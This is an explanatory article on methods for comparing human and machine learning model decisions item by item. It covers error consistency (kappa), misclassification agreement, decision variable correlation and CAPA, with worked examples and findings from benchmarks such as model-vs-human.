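# Comparing human and model decisions to find recurring patterns in model errors

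## Why accuracy does not show how a model fails

Researchers compare human and model decisions by giving people and a machine learning model the same inputs, recording every answer, and comparing the answers to each input. The model may be an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, a language model, which answers in text, or a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. Cognitive scientists do this to learn whether a model is a good account of human perception. People who build or audit models do this to learn where a model goes wrong and whether its mistakes have something in common.

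An item is a single input, such as an image, a question, or a review, and an observer is any person or model that answers the items. The usual measure of an observer's performance is accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly, but accuracy does not show which items it missed. Two observers who each get 80 of 100 items right may miss the same 20 items or two completely different sets of 20.

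*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) distinguishes a decision rule, which maps inputs to outputs, from a strategy, which is the algorithm behind the rule. Quicksort and Mergesort are different strategies for sorting a list, but they share a decision rule because both always return the same sorted list. So even identical answers do not prove that two observers work the same way. Equal accuracy is much weaker evidence, because it does not require the answers to match.

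A model can be more accurate than people without making similar errors. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on sorting 80 black silhouettes of objects into 16 categories and compared the results with the published answers of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of them shared people's errors as closely as people share one another's. SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, beat human accuracy but fell well short of the human level on shared errors, while CLIP, a model of the same general type, came close to the human level on both. In 37% of all pairs of models, the more accurate model was less human-like. Eighty images are too few to separate models with similar scores, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap across the whole group.

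### Why errors say more than successes

When two observers both answer an item correctly, they give the same answer, because the task accepts only one. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* that when both are wrong, their answers may be the same or different. In a task with 16 categories, each item has 15 possible wrong answers.

High accuracy also makes two observers agree often, even if they have nothing else in common. If they work independently and are each right 95% of the time, both will be right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the items and both wrong on another 0.25%, so they will be right or wrong together on 90.5% of the items.

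Good observers make few errors, which leaves little to compare. At 95% accuracy, each observer makes only five errors on 100 items. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the standard measure of shared errors is undefined if neither observer makes any errors, because its formula then divides by zero. Experimenters therefore make the items harder by blurring images, adding noise, or reducing objects to outlines.

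Images can be so distorted that people's errors reveal little about how they recognise objects. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) examined human answers under 65 conditions of image distortion and found accuracy reliably above chance in 54. In the other 11, people may have been guessing, and a guess carries no information about how someone recognises a dog. For a comparison, Geirhos and colleagues require both observers to answer exactly the same items and to score above chance but below 100%.

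### Four outcomes on the same items

For one human and one model, every item falls into one of four cells. The following invented example has 100 items.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| **Human wrong** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The person's accuracy is 80% and the model's is 90%. Given those totals, the table's "only the human right" cell could hold anywhere from 0% to 10% of the items. At 0%, the person misses every item that the model misses, and at 10%, the person solves all of them. The models in these two cases would need quite different repairs, but an evaluator who sees only the accuracies cannot tell them apart.

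The 75 items that both observers answer correctly are the least informative about faults. A model can still answer some of them correctly for the wrong reason. For example, it may label a picture of a boat "boat" because of the water around the boat, and the label alone would not show this.

On the 15 items that only the model answers correctly, the model did better than this particular person, who may simply have had too little time. In the object-recognition experiments that Geirhos and colleagues used, for example, each image stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds. These items matter when deciding whether the model should take over a task, but they are of little use for finding the model's faults.

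It is unclear why the person and the model both get these five items wrong. The picture may be unreadable, the answer key may be mistaken, or the same feature may have misled both.

An evaluator searching for model faults should start with the remaining five items, which only the human answers correctly. The person's correct answer is evidence that the item contains enough information to solve it and that the answer key is right. Most other explanations for the error involve the model missing that information or relying on something else. In the example, these items make up half of the model's ten errors. No single item is conclusive, because a person guessing at random among 16 categories is right one time in 16 on average. Collecting answers from several people reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky guess for evidence.

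*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) applied this reasoning to a task in which observers identified tangrams, abstract figures made of flat geometric pieces, from written messages. For each trial, the analysis subtracted human accuracy from model accuracy, then averaged the differences over all trials whose message contained a given word. Models did worse than people with words that describe the parts of a tangram non-literally. The scores are relative to the average gap between models and people, so a low score shows that models fall furthest behind on that word, but not how large the raw gap is. Developers can still act on this result, unlike a single accuracy figure. The analysis also required many trials per word. Five failures can be listed, but finding the property shared by a larger set of failures (an "error slice") is a separate task.

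### Outcomes, wrong answers and evidence

The four-cell table records which items each observer gets right and which it gets wrong. A comparison of these outcomes uses all 100 items but leaves out what the observers answered. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues give the example of two systems with almost the same accuracy, one of which classifies bears as cats and the other as books. If both fail on the same pictures of bears, a comparison of outcomes treats them as identical, though most people would not.

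To tell them apart, the evaluator has to compare the wrong answers on items that both observers miss. The example has only five such items, so the comparison requires a larger or harder set. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding of the course, or the question may be easy to misread.

Neither comparison shows which parts of the input an observer relied on. This information matters as much for the 75 shared successes as for the errors, but the answers do not contain it, so the evaluator must collect more data. For the model, this is usually the output of a saliency method, which scores how much each part of the input mattered to the answer. For people, it is the parts of the input that they marked as justifying their answers.

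*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared models' scene descriptions with people's and sorted the models' errors into types. For multimodal large language models, the only type that remained significant was "spatial dependence" error, which suggests that these models sometimes base their descriptions on different regions of the image than people do. This difference in evidence can easily go unnoticed, because spatial dependence errors reduced similarity to human descriptions less than any other type. Descriptions without any identified error had an average similarity of 0.71 to the human descriptions, compared with 0.56 for those with a spatial dependence error and 0.38 for those with a hallucination, where the model describes something that is not in the picture.

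### Where the method comes from

The idea of analysing single answers predates the models. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, mostly relied on averages over many trials, and often over many people. In 1964, in a paper on how consistently listeners detect sounds, David Green called this approach "molar" and proposed a "molecular psychophysics". He argued that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. According to Geirhos and colleagues, he also expected accuracy to lose its value as a test of such theories once they became good enough. Vision research has since reached that point, with image classifiers that match or exceed human accuracy.

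In later work on hearing, Berg (1992), in *A profile analysis model*, related the stimulus on each trial to the listener's response and used this to estimate how much weight the listener gave to each frequency component of a complex sound. These weights, which could not be calculated from an average score, are an early measurement of the evidence an observer uses, obtained from responses alone.

Error consistency measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It is based on kappa, a statistic from a different field. When two people sort the same cases into categories, the share of cases on which they agree can be badly misleading. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes two observers who agree on 68% of cases, which is exactly what independent ratings would produce. Jacob Cohen published the kappa coefficient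 in 1960 as a correction, and *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) describes it as a measure of chance-corrected agreement between two raters on unordered categories. Geirhos and colleagues created error consistency by applying kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong, instead of to the answers themselves.

### Who "the human" is

In the row labels of the table above, "human" means the human reference, which is the set of answers an evaluator compares with the model's. This can be one person's answers, a panel's answers, the panel's majority answer, or the label in the dataset. A model can score differently against each.

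*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, has only one human response per image because each participant saw different images. The models' error consistency with those responses was between 0.15 and 0.45. To judge whether 0.45 is low, we would need to know how well two people agree on the same images, which can't be measured with one response per image.

People differ widely in both their accuracy and which images they get wrong. Among the ten observers in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette data, accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.84, and error consistency between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.49. A model compared with only one of these people could therefore look very similar to humans or barely similar, depending on the person. Using a panel mostly solves this problem, and the method of combining its members made little difference here. Each model's result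 changed by at most 0.013 between averaging its scores against the ten individuals and scoring it once against the share of people who got each image right.

Taking a majority vote among human coders discards individual slips before the comparison with a model begins. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) held the texts, the instructions and the language models' outputs fixed and changed only the reference. The models generally agreed more with the majority label of three human coders than with the coders taken one at a time. Comparing a model's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two individual people would therefore be unfair, because the majority label is easier to match.

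Scoring people against the majority only partly fixes this, because each person's own vote helped form the majority. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which scores individual raters against a panel this way, therefore calls its figure mildly optimistic. The effect can be large with a small panel. If three raters each answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, each would match the majority 75% of the time, while an outsider tossing a fourth coin would match it only 50% of the time. Leaving each rater's own vote out of the majority they are scored against removes this advantage.

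Scoring against the majority answer also hides disagreement among people. An item on which six of ten people chose "A" is treated the same as one on which all ten did. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), leading vision-language models appeared more certain than the human panel on 21 to 24 of 24 pairs of charts. Given the small number of votes, a predictor whose confidence matched the panel's would have looked more certain on about 11. A model that always chose the more popular chart would score perfectly against the majority answer, however overconfident it was. *Aligned Machine* (2026) argues that with many answers per item, an evaluator can also distinguish a model that follows the majority from one that sides with a minority.

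The dataset label decides what counts as right for both the human and the model. On silhouettes, the label doesn't depend on the people tested, because a silhouette made from a photograph of a bear is labelled "bear" whether or not anyone recognises it. On other tasks, the label is itself a human answer. When Athreya and Malladi asked which of three objects was the odd one out, the correct answer was the one most people had picked. Using that majority answer as the human reference too would leave the "human wrong" row of the table empty, so there would be no human errors for a model to share.

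## Measuring whether humans and a model fail on the same items

Geirhos and colleagues calculate error consistency in three steps, which the invented 100-item table can illustrate. The calculation uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it works the same way with 16 answer options or a thousand.

### From agreement to kappa

Observed agreement is the share of items that both observers get right or both get wrong. In the table it is (75 + 5) / 100 = 0.80.

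Expected agreement is the share that two independent observers with the same accuracies would reach. "Independent" means that knowing the person missed an item tells us nothing about whether the model missed it. If the accuracies are p1 and p2, independent observers are both right with probability p1 × p2 and both wrong with probability (1 − p1) × (1 − p2), so

expected agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

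For the person (0.8) and the model (0.9), this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that any pair could have above it:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 0 means the two observers agree as often as independent observers would. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and a negative kappa means their errors overlap less than chance would predict. In the example, independent observers with these accuracies would share two errors on average, while this pair shares five.

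Kappa cannot reach 1 for this pair. The person makes 20 errors and the model makes 10, so even if the person also misses all 10 items the model misses, there are 10 others that only the model gets right. In general, observed agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p1 − p2|, which is 0.90 here, so kappa cannot exceed (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26 ≈ 0.62. Observed agreement also cannot fall below |p1 + p2 − 1|. The table below keeps both accuracies fixed and changes only how many errors the two share.

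| Items only the human gets right | Shared errors | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

Adding or removing one shared error changes kappa by almost 0.08, so a few items can change the result a lot. Kappa also gives equal weight to the items that only the human solves and the items that only the model solves. An evaluator looking for model faults therefore still needs the results for each item.

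### Kappa as a measure of shared difficulty

With several people, each item has a human accuracy of its own, namely the share of people who got it right. Athreya and Malladi show that kappa then has a second form. Let m be 1 for an item the model gets right and 0 for an item it gets wrong, and let p be the human accuracy on that item. The agreement on one item is mp + (1 − m)(1 − p). After averaging over all items and subtracting the expected agreement, everything cancels except twice the covariance of m and p:

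κ = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement)

The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. With the single person in the example, mp equals 1 on the 75 items that the model and the person both get right, so its average is 0.75. The product of the averages is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the covariance is 0.03. Twice that is 0.06, and 0.06 / 0.26 is again 0.23.

The covariance in this form is positive when people do better on the items the model gets right than on the items it gets wrong. In the example, the person solved 75 of the 90 items that the model solved (83%) but only 5 of the 10 that it missed (50%). If the two percentages had been equal, kappa would have been zero. So kappa measures whether the items that are hard for people also tend to be hard for the model, but it doesn't show why an item is hard for either of them.

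Accuracy fixes only the averages of m and p, so their covariance can still vary considerably. On the silhouettes, SigLIP was right on 84% of the images, and its correctness on each image had a correlation of 0.53 with human accuracy on that image. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic that also takes images, was right on 78%, with a correlation of 0.81.

A panel's average, like a majority vote, may be easier to match than one person's answers, which would make the human-human ceiling too low. Athreya and Malladi checked this by scoring each of their ten people against the average of the other nine. The mean kappa was 0.487, almost the same as the 0.489 from comparing people in pairs. Individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. The most human-like models scored 0.54 to 0.59, above the average person but below the highest-scoring one.

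### What the accuracies do to kappa

Kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. When both observers are perfect, kappa is undefined, as the previous section mentioned. When exactly one is perfect, Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is always 0. For example, if the model gets everything right and the person gets 80% right, they agree on 80% of the items. The expected agreement is also 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so kappa is 0. The covariance form gives the same result, because a model that is always right has no variation that could correlate with human difficulty. The same holds for an observer who is always wrong. A kappa of 0 usually suggests that two observers err independently, but when one observer is perfect, it only means that this observer made no errors to compare.

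Unequal accuracies below 100% limit kappa less drastically, by capping observed agreement at 1 − |p1 − p2|, but the limit can still be severe. In the 2020 experiments that introduced the measure, people named 87% of line-drawing images correctly on average, and the image classifier ResNet-50 named 14%. For two observers with exactly those accuracies, kappa cannot exceed about 0.05, even if the less accurate one fails on every image that the other fails on.

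This matters for the human-human ceiling. Klein and colleagues point out that people's accuracies are usually closer to one another's than to a model's, so we should expect higher kappas between people than between people and a model. Part of a model's shortfall from the ceiling may therefore reflect only this difference in accuracy.

### Kappa as the share of copied outcomes

What does a kappa of 0.5 amount to? Klein and colleagues suggest imagining that the model copies the person's outcome (right or wrong) on some share c of the items. On the rest, it is right or wrong independently of the person. If the two have equal accuracies, they agree on every copied item and on the expected share of the others:

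observed = c + (1 − c) × expected

Substituting this into the formula for kappa gives κ = c. So when the accuracies are equal, a kappa of 0.5 is what we would see if the model copied half of the person's outcomes. The copying is hypothetical and serves only to interpret kappa, so the model need not work this way internally.

With unequal accuracies, the result needs a correction factor. If p is the accuracy of the observer whose outcomes get copied,

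κ = c × 2p(1 − p) / (1 − expected agreement)

The factor depends on who copies whom. In the 100-item example, if the model copies the person, the factor is 0.32 / 0.26 ≈ 1.23 and the copied share is 19%. If the person copies the model, the factor is 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69 and the copied share is 33%. Both cases give the same table and the same kappa of 0.23.

The factor can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose a person is right on 80% of the items and two models each copy 20% of the person's outcomes. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 70%, their kappas are about 0.25 and 0.17. The first model looks more human-like, even though both copy equally often.

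The distortion disappears when people are right on exactly half of the items. The factor is then 1 regardless of the model's accuracy, and kappa equals the copied share. Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend choosing items on which human answers are right and wrong equally often.

Following this advice does not remove the cap on kappa. If people are right half the time and a model is right 90% of the time, kappa cannot exceed 0.2, because the model makes too few errors to match most of the human ones. The advice also does not suit questions with two options, because someone who is right half the time may be guessing. With 16 categories, that accuracy still reflects real recognition.

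The same paper later recommends aiming for a human accuracy of around 75%, and not more than 90%, to avoid ceiling effects and keep participants motivated. This conflicts with its earlier advice, but the compromise has only a modest downside. With people at 75%, the factor is 1.25 for a model at 90% and 0.83 for a model at 60%. An experimenter comparing models of very different accuracies has more reason to move towards 50% human accuracy than one comparing models of similar accuracy.

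Another option is to rescale kappa between its theoretical limits, a proposal by Veli Safak that Klein and colleagues mention. Dividing the example's 0.23 by its maximum of 0.62 gives 0.375, meaning that the pair shares three more errors than expected by chance, out of a possible eight more. But when the maximum is very small, dividing by it also magnifies the noise.

For language models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) replaces right-or-wrong outcomes with the probabilities each model assigns to the answer options. Its measure, CAPA, derives the expected agreement from the average probability each model assigns to the correct answer. It also considers whether two models favour the same wrong answer. According to Klein and colleagues, CAPA shares many properties of error consistency, so their cautions apply to it too.

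### How uncertain a single kappa is

A kappa from 100 items is an estimate that would change with another 100 items of the same kind. The bootstrap estimates how much it would vary. The evaluator draws 100 items at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items come up several times and others not at all. Each item keeps both the person's outcome and the model's. The evaluator calculates kappa for this new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these kappas is the confidence interval.

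For large samples, a formula can also approximate this interval. Geirhos and colleagues warn that Cohen's original formula is wrong, although many publications still use it. The corrected version gives an interval from about 0 to 0.46 for the 100-item table, so the true kappa could be close to zero or close to what Athreya and Malladi measured between pairs of people.

The bootstrap has a weakness when an observer makes very few errors. Suppose a model misses 2 of 40 items. About 13% of the resampled sets will contain neither of those two items, so the model will look perfect and kappa will be zero. Klein and colleagues found that with few trials and accuracies near 0 or 100%, these zeros pull the estimates below the true value. (A trial is one item answered once by one observer.)

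They also describe a significance test against chance, which simulates two independent observers. Each simulation first draws an accuracy for each observer from the range compatible with the data, since 80 right answers out of 100 could come from someone whose true rate is 75% or 85%. It then draws right or wrong for every item and calculates kappa. The p-value is the share of simulated kappas at least as far from zero as the observed kappa.

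For the 100-item table, Fisher's exact test, a standard test of nearly the same hypothesis, gives a p-value of about 0.025. So there is fair evidence that the person and the model share more errors than chance would produce, but very little information about how many more. Kappa differed significantly from zero in most of the conditions where Klein and colleagues compared CLIP with individual people, but that alone does not establish that CLIP is more human-like than another model whose kappa is also above zero.

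### Planning a study

Before an experiment, there are no answers to resample, but the copying model can generate artificial ones. The experimenter chooses two accuracies and a kappa, calculates the copied share that would produce them, simulates many experiments, and checks how much the measured kappa varies between them.

In the simulations of Klein and colleagues, which assumed a true kappa of 0.5 and two equally accurate observers, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. The corrected large-sample formula gives the same width for observers who are right 75% of the time, and it can be used to fill in other cases:

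| Items | Both 75% accurate | Both 90% accurate | Both 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Raising the accuracy of both observers from 75% to 95% doubles the width of the confidence interval, because there are fewer errors to compare. Halving the width takes four times as many items. As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer.

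That is a lot to ask of a person in a laboratory, and experimenters have often collected less and reported no intervals. Klein and colleagues cite *LAION-C* as an example. Its 19 participants completed 11,400 trials, a large total, but each person completed only 600, spread over several kinds of distortion.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

The best-known application of error consistency is the model-vs-human benchmark. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 image models with people on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets each use a single type of alteration: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, images repainted in the style of a painting, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve sets distort photographs, in most cases at several strengths,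 such as different levels of blur or noise.

The human data come from 90 observers and 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the observer chose one of 16 categories. Most of the models cannot process an image repeatedly, and the short display and noise limit how much the brain can do so. People might have done better with more time, so the results describe human vision when images are shown briefly.

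The team collected new human data for the twelve distortions because different people had seen different images in the older experiments. They tested a small number of observers on many trials each, rather than a large online sample, to control timing, screen, and viewing distance. Four people judged each of the twelve distorted sets, and five to ten judged each of the others.

To score a model, the benchmark calculates kappa between the model and one person within one condition, such as a single noise level, then averages over conditions, over people, and finally over the 17 sets. If all noise levels went into one calculation, kappa would rise simply because the model and the person would both do worse on the noisiest images. Calculating kappa separately for each level means that it reflects which images are hard at the same level of noise.

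For the distorted sets, the scores exclude the easiest level, which is close to an ordinary photograph, and every level at which people were right less than 20% of the time and may have been guessing.

CLIP had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.281, and the lowest score was 0.138. Noisy Student, a classifier trained on 300 million images, is the clearest example of why the chance correction matters. It was the most accurate model, at 83%, and had the highest observed agreement with people, at 0.764 compared with CLIP's 0.758. But its error consistency (kappa) was only 0.169, near the bottom of the list, because almost all of its agreement with people came from both being right often.

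The average over 17 sets combines two different patterns. On twelve sets, the best models were more accurate than people, but more accurate models did not have higher error consistency. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict, and blur), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues took the second pattern to mean that more robust models make more human-like errors. The cap could also explain part of the trend, because on these five sets a model that becomes more accurate also moves closer to human accuracy, which raises the highest kappa it can reach. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the trend comes from this.

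Most models shared more errors with one another than with people, and training data seemed to affect this overlap more than design did. On edge drawings, kappa was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on the same photographs. It was 0.10 between ResNet-50 and a second ResNet-50 trained on repainted versions of the photographs. On silhouettes, the two values were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.67.

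### What survives when the scores have intervals

Klein and colleagues recalculated the benchmark with a bootstrap that covered the entire procedure, from individual comparisons to the final average. The main conclusion, that people share errors with one another more than with any of the 52 models, still held.

The reanalysis did not support most of the small differences between models. In the ranking by error consistency, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours, which is unsurprising because the original scores are so close, with fifteen of the 52 between 0.196 and 0.212. The broad order was still fairly stable. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the bootstrap rankings, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. (Klein and colleagues read the 0.88 itself as the share that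 kept their order, which understates the ranking's stability.) Models at opposite ends of the ranking are therefore probably different, though neighbouring models may not be.

Results for a single distortion are less certain than the overall average. For images with scrambled phase, a distortion that displaces the patterns of light and dark in a picture, the intervals were much wider. The ranking of the models also varies across the 17 sets. The evidence for which model errs most like people on one kind of image is therefore weaker than the evidence for the overall ranking.

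Two models may differ in how human-like they are even if their intervals overlap. All models are tested on the same images, so an unusual sample of images may raise or lower two scores together. Athreya and Malladi note that a paired bootstrap, which recalculates the difference between two models on each resampled set, gives a tighter interval than comparing two separate intervals. It might show that some neighbours in the ranking do differ.

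Two other problems would remain even with very narrow intervals. The bootstrap resamples images, not people, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only four observers on most sets. It also does not correct for unequal accuracies, which favour the comparisons between people. Klein and colleagues considered dropping the conditions in which a model's accuracy was too far from the human level, but decided against it because each model would then have its own set of conditions and the scores would no longer be comparable. The gap between people and models is therefore statistically reliable, but some unknown part of it comes from how often they err rather than which items they miss.

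Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks neural networks by how closely they resemble the brain in activity and behaviour, uses the same human data. It does not store the networks' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues could not resample them. Instead, they used the copying model to simulate answers that matched each published kappa and the recorded human accuracy. They assumed that each network's accuracy was halfway between the lowest and highest values its kappa allowed. CLIP again ranked first, but any of the top ten networks could have been second. The intervals from this simulation depend on assumed accuracies, so they are weaker evidence than the recalculation of model-vs-human, which used the original answers.

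## Comparing the wrong answers themselves

Error consistency treats all wrong answers the same. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes it for a truck, the item counts as agreement.

### Misclassification agreement

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues proposed misclassification agreement to capture this difference. It also uses Cohen's kappa, but applies it to the answers instead of to whether they were right. The evaluator discards every item that either observer got right and counts how often each combination of wrong answers occurs among the rest. In this invented example, a person and a model misclassified the same 20 pictures in a task with 16 categories, and all their wrong answers fall into three of those categories.

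| | Model: dog | Model: bear | Model: truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: dog** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| **Person: bear** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| **Person: truck** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The two gave the same wrong answer on 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 pictures, so observed agreement is 0.65. Expected agreement is the product of the two observers' shares for each answer, summed over all answers: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.35. Misclassification agreement is therefore (0.65 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.46. Without the correction, two observers could score higher just because both say "dog" whenever they are unsure.

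The correction is imperfect when there are few answer options, because it does not exclude the correct answer, which neither observer can have chosen. With 16 equally common categories, random wrong answers coincide 1/15 of the time and the formula uses 1/16, a negligible difference. With four categories, random errors produce a misclassification agreement of about 0.11 rather than 0. With two, both observers must give the same wrong answer, so the measure is useless.

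Its main weakness is that joint errors are scarce. For the 20 pictures above, the corrected large-sample formula for kappa gives an interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.78. Collecting even 20 joint errors can take a large experiment. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would both be wrong on only about 26 of 1,000 items, even if their error consistency were 0.5.

### Confusion patterns without shared items

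Class-level error divergence, from the same paper, compares two observers' wrong answers within each true category, so the observers can have judged different pictures. For each category, the evaluator calculates the share of each observer's errors that went to each wrong answer. When the person misses a cat, for example, the answer might be "dog" 80% of the time and "truck" 20%, while the model's shares are the reverse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two sets of shares are, from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. In this example it is about 0.28. The class-level error divergence is the average over all categories, with more weight for those that produced more errors.

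An evaluator can calculate this from a published confusion matrix, the table of how often an observer gave each answer to each category, even if nobody kept the individual responses. The evaluator can also use the measure to compare one experimental condition with another, but it cannot show whether two observers mistook the same cats for dogs.

Small error counts distort this measure too, since two observers can have a low divergence simply because they made few errors. Before calculating the shares, the method adds half an error to every possible answer so that one or two errors don't produce extreme shares. With 16 categories, this lowers the divergence in the cat example from 0.28 to about 0.14 if each observer made ten errors, and to about 0.25 if each made 100.

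### Do similar errors go with similar processing?

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues tested both measures on pairs of models, whose internal activations they could record. They used 17 datasets: 14 image sets from the model-vs-human benchmark, ImageNet-A (natural photographs that are hard for classifiers), and two collections of kitchen videos. Their main measure of internal similarity was centred kernel alignment, which is high when two networks represent the same images as similar to one another. Within each dataset, they checked whether pairs with higher internal similarity also made more similar errors. The table shows some of the rank correlations. The last column uses class-level error similarity, which is 1 / (1 + divergence).

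| Dataset | Error consistency | Misclassification agreement | Class-level error similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| MPII-Cooking videos | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Epic-Kitchen videos | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Images repainted in another style | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Blurred images | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Colour and greyscale photographs | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Most of the correlations are substantial, which supports using errors as indirect evidence about processing. No measure was best on every dataset. Misclassification agreement followed internal similarity more closely than error consistency did on only four of the 17 datasets, so it is better used alongside error consistency than in place of it. Misclassification agreement failed on the colour and greyscale photographs, where average accuracy was 98% and there were hardly any joint errors. The class-level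 measure failed on Epic-Kitchen, a failure the paper attributes to a few activities making up most of the data.

The two item-level measures also need to be calculated separately for each dataset. When the researchers pooled all the altered image sets, the correlation between error consistency and misclassification agreement was −0.23, although it was positive within every set. Heavy distortion tends to produce high error consistency and low misclassification agreement, and easy images tend to produce the reverse, so the pooled correlation mostly reflects differences in difficulty.

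All of this evidence comes from comparing models with one another. The study had no recordings from human brains, so it cannot show that a model with human-like errors also processes images as people do.

### Comparing graded evidence

An answer also doesn't show how close the observer came to giving a different one. Two observers may both correctly label a picture "cat", one easily and the other after almost choosing "dog". Signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, represents this difference with a decision variable, a graded quantity that leads to one answer above a threshold and another below it. Decision variable correlation measures how closely two observers' decision variables rise and fall together across images. It uses correct answers as well as errors, so high accuracy does not leave it short of data.

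Earlier work estimated this correlation from people's choices between two options, but Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, estimated it from internal activity. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction in an observer's activity that best separated the two. Each image's position along that direction was its decision variable. They then correlated two observers' positions separately within each category, so that the result would not simply reflect both observers' ability to tell cars from chairs. Finally, they corrected for noise by measuring how well two halves of the same observer's neurons, or of a network's units, agreed with each other.

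The biological observers were two macaques, with recordings from about 100 neurons per animal in visual areas V4 and IT while they viewed 3,200 images. The monkeys correlated at 0.57 with each other and at an average of 0.29 with 43 image classifiers. Classifiers with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, tended to be less similar to the monkeys (r = −0.70). Thirteen models trained on larger datasets averaged only 0.24. Even the raw pixels correlated at 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys, so part of the models' modest similarity may come from simple properties of the pictures.

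Qian and colleagues also re-examined the low kappas between people and models on edge drawings. Unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be, and in their formula the limit depends only on the accuracy gap d. Kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), which is 0.20 for a gap of 0.5. Kappa was low where the gap was large, so they conclude that the low human-model values partly reflect unequal accuracy. Unequal accuracy is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the monkeys and models still differed on a measure without this limit.

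Another cause of the high kappas between models was the way the original analysis combined the probabilities of the classifiers' 1,000 categories into 16, which made the models strongly favour some answers. When Qian and colleagues trained a new classifier on each network's internal activity, accuracy rose, this bias shrank, and the models shared fewer errors. In a simulation, adding the same bias to two observers raised kappa but left the underlying decision variable correlation unchanged.

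Insensitivity to bias can help a researcher who is studying how networks represent objects and wants to remove a bias introduced by the conversion to 16 categories. It is a disadvantage in an audit of a deployed model, because users will see the errors caused by any bias in the model's actual answers. Decision variable correlation describes what a simple classifier could extract from a network, which can differ from what the network answers. The monkeys only looked at the images and gave no answers.

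### Answer probabilities in language models

Language models provide graded evidence more directly, because they assign a probability to each answer option. CAPA, the measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asks how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to these probabilities. For one question, that is the sum of p1 × p2 over all options, and observed agreement is the average over questions. If P1 and P2 are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option, and every question has k options, then

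expected agreement = P1P2 + (1 − P1)(1 − P2) / (k − 1)

CAPA is then (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), as in kappa. Suppose that on every four-option question, two models each assign probability 0.6 to the correct option, 0.3 to one wrong option, and 0.05 to each of the other two. If the 0.3 goes to the same wrong option for both models, observed agreement is 0.455, expected agreement is 0.413, and CAPA is 0.07. If it goes to different wrong options, observed agreement falls to 0.393 and CAPA to −0.04.

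The two models in the first case have identical probabilities, yet they score only 0.07. CAPA reaches 1 only when both models are certain of the same answers, so an uncertain model scores low even when compared with itself. Comparing each model with itself would show how much of a low score comes from uncertainty.

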